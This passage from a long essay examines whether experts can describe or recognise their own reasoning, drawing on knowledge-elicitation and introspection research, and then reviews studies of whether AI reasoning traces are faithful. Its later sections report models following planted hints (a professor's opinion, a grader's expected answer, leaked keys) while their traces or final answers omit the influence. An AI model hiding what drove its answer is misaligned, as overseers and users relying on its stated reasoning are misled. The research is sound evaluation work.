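Others have since applied the 70% figure to experts in general. The blog Learnlets, in *experts and explanations* (2022), reports it as the share of what experts do that they can't access, and the training company MindEdge says Clark and colleagues argue that experts can't tell you 70% of what they do. The surgical studies involved only a handful of surgeons and two emergency procedures, so they don't support such a general claim. A teacher may also leave out a step they are aware of because it seems too obvious to mention or because the lesson is short. But the list of 46 steps came from surgeons too, so it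 lacks anything that none of them could put into words, and the true share of omissions could be higher than the table suggests. The studies do support the more modest conclusion that a skilled person's unprompted description can leave out more than half of the decisions and still satisfy the person who gave it.

### What better questions recover

Sullivan and her colleagues also interviewed the three surgeons about the same procedure. The surgeons mentioned an average of 20 of the 46 steps when they described it in their own way, and 31 when the interviewers prompted them systematically. People can therefore report much of what they omit if they are prompted, and early interviews failed partly because of the interviewers.

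Psychologists and engineers developed many techniques for helping experts describe how they reason. *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, by Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, brought these together from research on judgement, human factors, cognitive science and expert systems. One of them, Gary Klein's critical decision method, starts from a real incident that tested the expert's skill. The interviewer builds a timeline, goes back to each point where the expert's view of the situation changed, and asks what they noticed there and what a less experienced person would have missed. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in the early 1990s with nurses who cared for premature babies and could often tell that a baby had an infection before tests showed it. When asked in general how they knew, the nurses tended to credit intuition or experience, but when taken back through particular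 cases, they named specific signs, some of which were not in the textbooks of the time.

Other techniques change the task. An interviewer might give a clinician half the usual information, or two minutes instead of twenty, and see what the clinician asks for first. In laddering, the interviewer takes a term the expert has used and keeps asking either "How can you tell?" or "Why does it matter?", gradually building a hierarchy of concepts. In card sorting, the expert sorts cards, each naming a disease or a type of rock, into groups and then says what distinguishes the groups.

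Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues compared several such techniques in controlled experiments in the late 1980s, using fields such as the classification of igneous rocks. They turned each session's output into if-then rules, then measured how much it contained and how long it had taken to get. Asking experts to think aloud while they worked did badly because the recordings took a long time to analyse and yielded relatively little. Card sorting and laddering did well for the time they took, although they look more like games than interviews. Results also varied with the type of knowledge, the task and the expert's personality, so no technique was best for everything.

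D'Agapeyeff thought the problem was exaggerated. His company, Expertech, sold software for building expert systems, and he drew on experience with some 2,000 sets of rules. In his view, experts who volunteered produced more knowledge than anyone could use when an engineer kept prompting them as they worked on actual cases. The best prompt was the half-finished program. When it made a mistake on a new combination of facts, the expert would often blurt out a rule involving factors nobody had mentioned before.

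D'Agapeyeff had something to sell, and he concedes that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His method is still sensible, because it asks experts to react to particular errors rather than to give a theory of their own reasoning. But he judges a program by whether it works for its users, and a rule that an expert produces to correct a wrong answer may give the right answer from then on even if the expert had never used that rule. Many in the field came to a similar view. Schmalhofer and colleagues describe a shift around 1990 from extracting knowledge to modelling, in which expert and engineer together construct something that a computer can run. This was a reasonable way to build software, but it meant giving up the claim that the rules had already been in the expert's head.

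Another way around the bottleneck is to have a program work out rules from the expert's decisions. Gaines and Shaw show this with 24 imaginary patients, for whom the decision is hard contact lenses, soft lenses or none. Each patient has an age group, a type of prescription, astigmatism or none, and normal or reduced tear production. One algorithm produces nine rules, all of which begin with tear production. Another also produces nine, but three of them don't use it. The second set can rule out lenses for an older, long-sighted patient with astigmatism without the slow, expensive tear test that the first set requires. The two sets agree on all 24 patients, so an optician's decisions alone would not show which set, if either, resembled the optician's reasoning.

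### Whose reasoning the AI is supposed to match

Pooling several experts' explanations is among the most effective ways to fill gaps in what one expert can explain. In 1994, Chin-Jung Chao and Gavriel Salvendy recorded six expert programmers as they tracked down faults, then had them explain their procedures. A single programmer's explanation covered 29% to 53% of the relevant knowledge, depending on the kind of task, while all six together covered 62% to 88%.

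However, the fuller account combines what several people said. This matters little for a list of considerations, because a sign of infection is still valid if only one nurse mentions it. It matters more for strategy, because a procedure assembled from six programmers' accounts may be one that none of them follows. In that case, a model that followed it exactly would not reason like any of the six.

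Experts also disagree, as the specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions did. Gaines and Shaw's software includes a tool that compares how different people describe the same cases and separates disagreements about words from disagreements about substance. Two experts may use the same term for the same distinction (consensus), different terms for the same distinction (correspondence), the same term for different distinctions (conflict), or different terms for different distinctions (contrast). Conflict can lead to a mistaken endorsement. Suppose two clinicians both say they look for a "toxic" patient, but one means pale and drowsy and the other means breathing fast. Both could read the word in a model's reasoning trace and recognise their own approach. Correspondence can lead to the opposite mistake, in which an expert rejects a trace because it uses an unfamiliar name for a familiar idea.

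The same tool can also usefully compare one expert with themselves at a later date. D'Agapeyeff found that experts hold contradictory rules of thumb and don't notice until two of them apply to the same case. But when his company persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions, they agreed on draft rules for all four. People with similar training would be expected to agree on explicit rules for routine conditions, and their agreement doesn't establish that they all diagnose that way. D'Agapeyeff thought that general practitioners jump to a diagnosis and then check that it fits, and that they may at first be reluctant to admit it.

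One expert's endorsement is evidence, at most, that the model reasons like that expert. If cardiologists use two different strategies and a model uses one of them, some cardiologists will think it reasons as they do and others will find its reasoning alien, and both groups may be right.

### Skill that resists being written down

All of these techniques assume that experts could state the missing knowledge as rules if they were asked in the right way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, an engineer, he accepted that beginners follow rules but denied that experts do. In his view, an experienced driver or chess master recognizes a situation from similar ones they have been in and sees at once what to do. If someone building a program insists on a rule, he thought, the expert has to fall back on the rules they learned as a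 beginner, and those go into the program.

Feigenbaum had noticed the same behaviour. Experts would agree to a rule and then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't really true. He concluded that there were many more special rules to find, while Dreyfus concluded that there were none.

To support this, the Dreyfus brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Dreyfus also often cited a study of US Air Force flying instructors, who taught students to scan the cockpit instruments in a fixed order. Researchers tracked the instructors' eyes in a simulator and found that the instructors did not follow that order, or any other rule the researchers could identify.

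The chess result is good evidence that a master can play well without deliberate calculation. It can't settle whether the master follows rules unconsciously, as Anderson's theory holds, or follows no rules at all. That dispute matters less for weighing an endorsement than it did for building expert systems, because on either view experts can't inspect their own reasoning process. The flying instructors are more directly relevant because they were competent and sincere, but their explicit account of their own method was wrong. They would presumably have approved of an automatic pilot that scanned the instruments in the order they taught.

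Dreyfus's pessimism about machines has held up less well. Neural networks learn from examples, much as he thought people do, and nobody has to state the rules for them. But without stated rules, they lack one of the few links that expert systems had between what the expert said and how the machine worked.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist of science Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone, and that each needed contact with people who had already built one. These people passed on some knowledge they didn't know they had. For example, the length of certain wires proved critical, but builders had copied a design with short ones before anyone realised why the length mattered.

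Collins later distinguished several reasons why knowledge stays tacit. People may keep it secret or not realise that a listener needs it, and better questions will often get them to explain it. Some skills, such as balancing on a bicycle, depend on the body. A physicist can write down the mechanics and an engineer can build a machine that uses them, even though no cyclist could learn to ride from the equations. For Collins, the hard case is knowledge that belongs to a community, such as how to cycle in traffic, where the right move depends on what other road users expect and tolerate.

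D'Agapeyeff gives an example from banking. The law in his day allowed simpler formalities for estates worth less than £5,000. An ordinary program would have applied the limit exactly, but an experienced bank official would also allow the simpler formalities for an estate of £5,200. D'Agapeyeff learned this by asking, so officials could put it into words. Collins would reply that the official also knows when not to bend the rule, that this depends on the bank, the family and the times, and that no list of exceptions will be complete. That seems right about bank officials, and probably about doctors too.

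An expert who compares a reasoning trace with their own way of thinking is therefore using an incomplete standard. On average, Sullivan's surgeons could name 20 of 46 steps unprompted. If a model's trace contained only those 20, a surgeon who checked it against such a description would find a perfect match but learn nothing about how the model handled the other 26. If the trace included some of the 26, the surgeon might take them for errors or padding, or might immediately recognise them as things they do but had never thought to mention.

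## Whether experts recognise their own reasoning when they see it

An expert who endorses an AI's reasoning has read a trace and judged it familiar, which is usually easier than describing their own reasoning. Polanyi pointed out that people can recognise faces they can't describe. Similarly, a surgeon who leaves out half the steps when teaching a procedure might see at once that a model had put one of those steps in the wrong place. Experts may therefore be able to recognise reasoning like theirs even if their descriptions of it have gaps.

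To recognise reasoning as their own, experts must compare it with something. This could be a memory of what they did on similar cases, or a belief about how competent people in their field reason, which they may never have checked against their own practice. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about which of the two people draw on when they explain themselves.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

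Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

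Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses using a theory about what sort of thing causes what sort of response. On this view, people would say they preferred a pair of stockings for its quality even if its position influenced them, because position doesn't seem a plausible reason. Their explanations are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising the pairs doubled the rate at which people gave the related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. But people explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Other people, who had only read a description of the experiment, guessed which word pairs would have an effect, and their guesses resembled the participants' reports and were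 wrong in similar ways.

This finding about outsiders matters more for endorsements than the stocking finding does. If any well-read outsider could explain a diagnosis the way the clinician who made it does, so could a language model that works quite differently from the clinician, as with the textbook derivation in the triangle exercise.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests and stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute. They also thought position was the wrong thing to ask about. Newell and Shanks (2014) explain this objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. If shoppers look at the stockings from left to right and prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the last, they will end up with the pair on the right, and will be telling the truth when they say they compared quality.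 Position only determined the order in which they looked. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one isn't unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics who rely on the stockings are mistaken about what people were introspecting about.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies couldn't show that people are never accurate. Newell and Shanks cite later experiments in which people identified the influences on their own judgements better than observers could. The claim that a person's account of their own reasoning is no more accurate than an observer's guess therefore seems too strong. Someone can still sincerely and fluently give a reason that is plausible but not the real one.

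### Remembering and inferring

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, studied when people's reports of their own thinking are reliable. In their model, a person working on a problem holds whatever they are attending to in short-term memory and can put it into words as they go. They can say a verbal thought directly, but they have to translate an image into words first, which takes a little time without changing the course of their thinking. But if an experimenter asks for something the person would not otherwise attend to, such as their reasons for a movement, they have to infer an answer, and the effort may change how they do the task.

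A report given afterwards can also be sound if the person is remembering one recent episode. After dozens of trials, the details have faded and often-repeated steps have become automatic. Someone who is then asked "How did you do these tasks?" has to piece together a general account from whatever they can recall. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained the inaccurate reports that other experimenters had collected, because they had asked about things people had never attended to.

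Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested part of this model in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. People who thought aloud did about as well as people who worked in silence (the average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03), although they tended to take longer. People who had to explain or justify their thinking performed differently, and often better. Explaining is therefore an extra activity that can change how people do the task. The meta-analysis doesn't show that people who think aloud report all their thinking, and Ericsson and Simon never expected them to report automatic steps or sudden recognition. Thinking aloud does seem to capture more than later recollection. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while deciding produced more material, and more about the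 steps leading to a choice, than people who reported afterwards.

Ericsson and Simon give an example that closely fits expert endorsement. Suppose an experimenter asks people who have just solved a problem whether they used subgoals. A "yes" is weak evidence, because people could say it without consulting their memory of the solution. If they immediately name a particular subgoal, and it fits the problem and the other evidence of how they worked, their answer is much harder to explain unless they remember using it. An expert's "That's how I would do it" is like the bare "yes". It is also a general statement, made after the event by someone who has just read a text that supplies the content.

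### Accepting reasons for a choice one didn't make

Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans (1975) found that people's reasons can change while their choices stay the same. In their puzzle, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show, for instance, B, L, 3 and 7, and the rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other." People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The right answer is B and 7, because only a B paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule, but most people choose B and 3. When the rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other," most people again choose B and 3, which is now correct.

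For the second rule, people said they were looking for a card that would prove the rule false, which is sound logic. But for the first, the same people said they were looking for cards that would prove it true. If sound logic had guided their choices, they should have used it for both rules. Wason and Evans suggested that people had chosen the cards named in the rule and found reasons afterwards.

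In a follow-up study published in 1976, researchers told different groups that different choices of cards were correct, and asked each group to explain why. People justified whichever answer they had been given, right or wrong, and were generally confident in their justifications. An expert who reads an AI's answer along with its reasons is in a similar position. The comparison is not exact, because few people have an established method for card puzzles, whereas a cardiologist has one for chest pain and could notice if the AI departed from it.

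People will even justify the opposite of their own choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked for reasons. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed about 13% of these switches at the time, and no more than 26% even including those they later said they had suspected. For the rest, people explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned earrings or a smile that their real choice lacked.

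Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. They found that people explained the switched choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed that participants weren't just afraid to say something odd had happened. In those interviews, 84% of those who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed a switch like that.

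In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the contents before the shoppers tasted or smelled their choice again and explained it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions. Of 160 people, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed answers, and many argued for it.

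These were ordinary volunteers with little at stake, so the detection rates don't carry over directly to professionals. A physician would presumably object to a swapped diagnosis more often than a shopper objects to swapped jam. Careful questioning also helps people notice a switch. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first guided people through describing how they had decided. In those cases, people detected 80% of the switches. Still, the experiments show that explaining easily and confidently why you agree with a line of reasoning is no sign that the reasoning was yours.

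People can also fail to recognise their own reasoning. Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) gave participants short reasoning problems, such as what follows about the fruit in a shop if none of its apples are organic (some of the fruit is not organic). Participants chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. They then read other people's arguments for different answers and decided whether to change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the one the participant had given. Of the participants who didn't notice the switch, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier.

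Participants rejected their own arguments more often when the answer was wrong, so they were probably thinking harder about whether an argument worked once they believed it was somebody else's. This made them better critics, but their rejection of an argument was poor evidence of how they reasoned themselves. An expert who dismisses an AI's reasoning trace with "I would never reason like that" may have noticed a flaw that is also in their own reasoning.

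### Inferring a policy from decisions

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what people had chosen but little about how they had chosen it. Another line of research tries to work out a person's *judgement policy*, the weight they give to each piece of information, or cue, and then tests whether the person knows their own policy.

Suppose a doctor says how likely they would be, from 0 to 100, to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of four imaginary patients:

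| Patient | Very high cholesterol | Diabetes | Family history of heart disease | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | 20 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 85 |
| C | yes | no | yes | 70 |
| D | no | yes | yes | 35 |

The two patients with very high cholesterol have an average rating of 77.5 and the other two have an average of 27.5, so very high cholesterol adds 50 points. The averages with and without diabetes are 60 and 45, a difference of 15. With and without a family history, they are both 52.5. This works because the cases are balanced. For example, one of the two patients with very high cholesterol has diabetes, and so does one of the two without it. With $C$, $D$ and $F$ equal to 1 when a factor is present and 0 when it is absent, the inferred policy is:

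$$\text{rating} = 20 + 50C + 15D + 0F$$

Suppose the doctor divides 100 points among the three cues by how much each mattered, and gives 45 to cholesterol, 25 to diabetes and 30 to family history. On the same scale, the inferred weights are 77, 23 and 0. The doctor believes family history accounted for almost a third of the decision, but it made no difference.

A formula with four adjustable numbers will fit any four ratings in this design exactly, so real studies need far more cases to tell a steady policy from a doctor's momentary wobbles. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, used 130 imaginary patients and 13 cues with 35 family doctors around Plymouth. They found each doctor's weights by multiple regression, which chooses the weights that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the ratings. Then they asked the doctors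 how much each cue had influenced them. These are the results for five of the cues:

| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors for whom it had a statistically clear effect in that direction (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Hypertension | 27 | 7 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 |
| Family history | 31 | 7 |

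The doctors mostly erred by saying that a cue had influenced them when it hadn't. If they said a cue had not influenced them, they were probably right. All the cues in the table are medically relevant, so a doctor would find it hard to admit ignoring one, such as arteriosclerosis. A model's trace that mentioned all five cues would look right to nearly all of these doctors, although most of them had let only a few cues affect their decisions.

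The doctors may have been reporting what they looked at. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 family doctors had to select each piece of information before they could see it. The importance they gave each piece was closer to how often they selected it than to how much it changed their decisions. A doctor may always ask about family history and sincerely call it important, but prescribe the same drug whatever the answer.

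Some researchers doubt that doctors know so little about their own policies. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such studies compare a statistical reconstruction of the doctor's policy with one based on the doctor's description, and a fault in either can cause a mismatch. Newell and Shanks add that a doctor might treat excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, because real patients often have both. If researchers make the two signs vary independently, as Evans and colleagues did with their cues, that doctor may rely on one in some cases and the other in the rest. The regression then gives each only a moderate weight, even though the doctor rightly considers both important.

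Questions about particular cases also produce better answers, as Ericsson and Simon would predict. David Lagnado and colleagues (2006) asked people learning a prediction task to say, after each prediction, how much they had relied on each cue, and their answers matched the inferred weights well. In a 2000 study of 19 flight instructors, the policies they stated in structured interviews predicted the judgements of 12 of them better than the inferred weights did. People seem to know more about their policies than they can convey in one set of ratings at the end of a long session.

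### Picking one's own policy out of a set

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty thought that having to rate cues might be why people seemed to lack insight into their own judgments, so they tested recognition instead. They inferred each student's judgment policy and asked the student to find it among those of the other participants. They did this in a 1989 study of how students judged job offers, and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), a study of how students judged possible room-mates. The students found their own policies far more often than chance would predict, and Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight." Many of the same students had shown only poor or moderate insight by the usual measure, which compares stated with inferred weights.

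This is the best evidence that experts might recognise reasoning they can't describe, but the participants were students judging everyday matters. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, ran the test with 32 of the Plymouth doctors about ten months after they had made their decisions. Each doctor saw twelve bar charts of inferred weights, one their own and eleven from colleagues, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. A doctor who guessed would include their own chart a quarter of the time. For the cholesterol drugs, 17 of 30 doctors included their own, and for drugs to prevent migraine, 12 of 30 did. For hormone replacement therapy only one of eight did, but that group is too small to mean much.

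Across the cholesterol and migraine tests combined, doctors picked the chart of their own policy as possibly theirs 48% of the time. Since they always picked three charts, they must have picked any given colleague's about 23% of the time, which makes them about twice as likely to pick their own. Their choices therefore carry some information, but a reviewer who relied on them would often be wrong.

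Newell and Shanks count this as evidence of insight in genuine experts. They note that some of Reilly and Doherty's students recognised their stated policies by remembering particular numbers they had given, whereas the doctors looked at charts ten months later. Harries was more cautious. If recognition drew on self-knowledge, the doctors who found their own charts should have been better at stating their weights, but they were barely better. For cholesterol drugs, the average correlation between stated and inferred weights was 0.68 for those who succeeded and 0.63 for those who failed, a difference that was not statistically significant.

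Harries also showed the doctors charts of the weights they and their colleagues had stated. The doctors were no better at recognising their own stated weights than their inferred ones. Those who recognised their stated weights tended to have given more typical ones than those who didn't, although a typical chart should be harder to pick out. Perhaps most doctors pick whichever chart looks like sound practice. A doctor who had described sound practice ten months earlier would then pick their own chart without remembering anything about it. This explains success with the inferred weights less easily, because those differed more from one doctor to another, so the doctors probably had some self-knowledge as well.

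A bar chart of weights also shows only which considerations count and how much. Nobody in these studies had to recognise a strategy.

### A recognition task that experts could do

Asking an expert whether a single trace seems familiar is much less informative than the Plymouth doctors' task, because an expert with nothing to compare the trace with can say yes to anything sensible. The doctors had to tell their own policy from other competent policies, and Harries could count how often they succeeded.

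In the most trustworthy version of such a task, experts would first record their own reasoning. A clinician could think aloud through a set of sepsis cases before seeing any AI output on them. Soon afterwards, the clinician would read several unlabelled accounts of the reasoning on those cases, one taken from their own recording and the others from colleagues who had reached the same conclusions through different reasoning. All the accounts would need to be in the same style, so that the clinician couldn't recognise their own by its wording. If the clinician can't pick out their own account, there is little reason to trust their claim that a model's account resembles their thinking.

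Specific questions would help too. A clinician who answered the case an hour ago can answer "Did the blood pressure change your estimate for this patient?" from memory, whereas "Is this how you think about sepsis?" invites them to describe good practice. The Plymouth results also suggest that when experts say they never use a cue on which a model relies heavily, this deserves more weight than their agreement about the cues they do use.

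A clinician who passed such a test would have shown that they can tell their own reasoning from their colleagues' on that kind of case. They could then say with some authority that a model's trace reads more like their own reasoning than like a colleague's, though they would still be judging only the trace.

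## Whether the visible reasoning shows what the AI did

A clinician who can tell their own reasoning from a colleague's may be right that a model's trace resembles their own reasoning. But that resemblance shows how the model reached its answer only if the trace is faithful, which researchers can test without asking experts. They can plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it, remove or change steps in the trace and see whether the answer changes, or examine the computation inside the model.

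### Planted hints

The usual hint test uses multiple-choice questions. A model answers each question once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model chose A without the hint and C with it, the hint very probably made the difference. The researchers, or another model acting as a judge, then check whether the trace acknowledges the hint:

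$$\text{admission rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

If a hint changes 30 answers and 12 of the traces mention it, the admission rate is 40%. In the other 18, the reader sees an argument for C that doesn't mention the professor.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran this test on two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length and detail are not evidence that a trace is complete.

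Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, on 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers. Admission rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 69.7% overall. The size of the model explained almost none of this variation, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Content | Admission rate |
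|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the question gives this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Traces were most likely to omit the influence of social pressure, which an expert can also easily miss. A model that defers to a professor can write an argument for the professor's answer that looks like independent reasoning.

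These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In Young's test, DeepSeek R1 had an admission rate of 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a judge that accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and possibly an update to the model. Even for the same traces, a second method of judging put the overall rate at 82.6%. Neither 25% nor 70% measures the faithfulness of AI reasoning in general, but both studies show that a model can follow a hint and write a coherent trace that omits it.

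The omission is much more common in the model's final answer to the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of Young's traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. An expert who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that the trace recorded.

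Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek R1. The model reported 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A helpful hint is harder for an expert to detect, because the answer is right and the argument for it may well be sound.

Emails, records and web pages also influence models at work. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this with 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model also received evidence of the user's politics. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or through a software tool. In their reasoning, all 15 models recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the evidence came through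 the tool, and less often when they had to infer the user's politics from raw material.

Some of those traces may have had no influence to record. Each scenario had two sides, and answers matched the user's side only about half the time, so some matches were probably coincidences. Coincidences would also make up a larger share of the matches when the evidence had less influence, which could explain part of the gap. Young's design is less open to this objection because it counts only answers that changed to one particular wrong option.

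Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source. They compared how often answers followed the preference while the trace omitted it, when the preference came from a tool and when it came from the user's message. With the instruction, the gap between the two narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed because the traces omitted more of what had come from the user's message.

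A trace is incomplete if it omits a hint that changed the answer. But no hint test can establish that a trace is accurate, because a trace that mentions the hint could still misdescribe everything else.

### Removing and replacing steps

An expert may endorse a trace because each step follows from the last as it would in their own work. If the model reached its answer through those steps, damaging them should make the answer worse. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps, and found that how much the answer depended on the trace varied considerably from task to task.

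A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in the reasoning traces of open-weight models had minimal effect on their answers to benchmark math questions. Quanta Magazine reports that removing half the steps barely hurt performance.

A model may have used a step even if removing that step doesn't change its answer. In the triangle exercise, a model that loses the line "25 + 144 = 169" can work it out again from the lengths of the legs. A person solving the problem on paper could do the same, and nobody would conclude that they had written the line without using it.

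Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step more precisely. They restarted a model 50 times from every point in its trace and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. With $V_t$ for that share just before step $t$, the importance of the step is the change it makes:

$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. These look like the same kind of self-check to a reader, but the first changed nothing. The second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%, so its importance was 0.42.

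Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the chance of a correct answer by clearly more than 10 percentage points. In a small model, Qwen3-1.7B with its extended thinking switched off, only 1.8% of steps in the main mathematics test were consequential. The researchers concede that a step can be logically necessary without being consequential. For example, if a model can evaluate a logical expression correctly from any point, no step changes its chance of a correct answer, even though the answer depends on each part of the expression.

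The measure is more revealing when the same model answers with and without a hint. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, this time with extended thinking, 100 stories in which most people thought the writer had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the writer had done nothing wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of the responses contained a consequential step. In most cases, the hint had in effect determined the verdict before the model wrote any reasons.

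Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced the reasoning entirely. The group trained models to find paths through mazes using traces of A\*, a standard search method that keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the shortest estimated route through it. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes one version with 50,000 training mazes and traces in structured English, so that a program can check whether each line is a valid step of the search. Models trained only on correct traces sometimes produced an invalid trace followed by a correct path. Models trained on incorrect or irrelevant traces instead performed no worse.

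Kambhampati's group concluded in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that a trace may help because it gives the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the words mean. The maze experiments show that a trace can improve answers without being a valid account of how to reach them, but they don't show that large commercial models usually work this way. In the geometry problem with the sign error, the content of a step mattered, since a similar sentence without that content had no effect.

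### What readers can tell from the text

Only one of these studies, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), asked people to judge traces. It tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentence in a trace had influenced a later one. To identify the actual influences, the researchers deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted sentence.

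The traces came from DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, working on 15 school arithmetic problems that both models solve easily. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each. For each question, they read a sentence from a trace and had to pick which of four earlier sentences it depended on. They also saw what the model wrote in place of the later sentence when the correct earlier one was missing. They earned bonuses for high scores and took almost a minute per question.

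On average, readers got 29% right, compared with 25% by guessing, and the best of them got 48%. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek R1's traces and 20.9%, below chance, on Qwen's. Readers often made the same mistakes. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence. The accuracy of these majority choices is listed as 42% in the paper's abstract but 40% in its main text. The 40% must be correct, because 40% of 25 is ten questions, while 42% would be ten and a half.

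In one of the test's questions, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has just written "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model wrote instead about what it should find first. Another earlier sentence, which repeats the sprint length from the problem, is a tempting choice, but removing it didn't change how the model continued, presumably because the model could still read the number in the problem.

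This kind of dependence differs from the one experts usually have in mind. A reader could know that the model multiplied 3 by 3 by 60 and still fail to guess which remark prompted the next. Levy and colleagues also didn't test readers on transcripts of people thinking aloud, where they might be just as bad at saying which sentence led to which. So the result undermines a reader's claim to see how each step led to the next, but it doesn't show that readers misunderstand the method in a trace.

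The readers were graduates but not domain experts, and they could not have used specialist knowledge on the arithmetic. Levy and colleagues found that readers with a background in science or technology did no better than the rest (28% against 30%) and suggest that expertise would not help, but this is a guess. A cardiologist reading a trace about chest pain might notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the findings listed above it, which none of these 80 people could have done.

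Du and colleagues gave AI judges a similar task, rating the importance of each step from the text. The best judge got one-ninth of the highest score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Models that the researchers trained specially for the task reached about half of the possible score when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. Experts mostly endorse reasoning that led to a right answer, and the important steps were harder to identify in that kind of reasoning.

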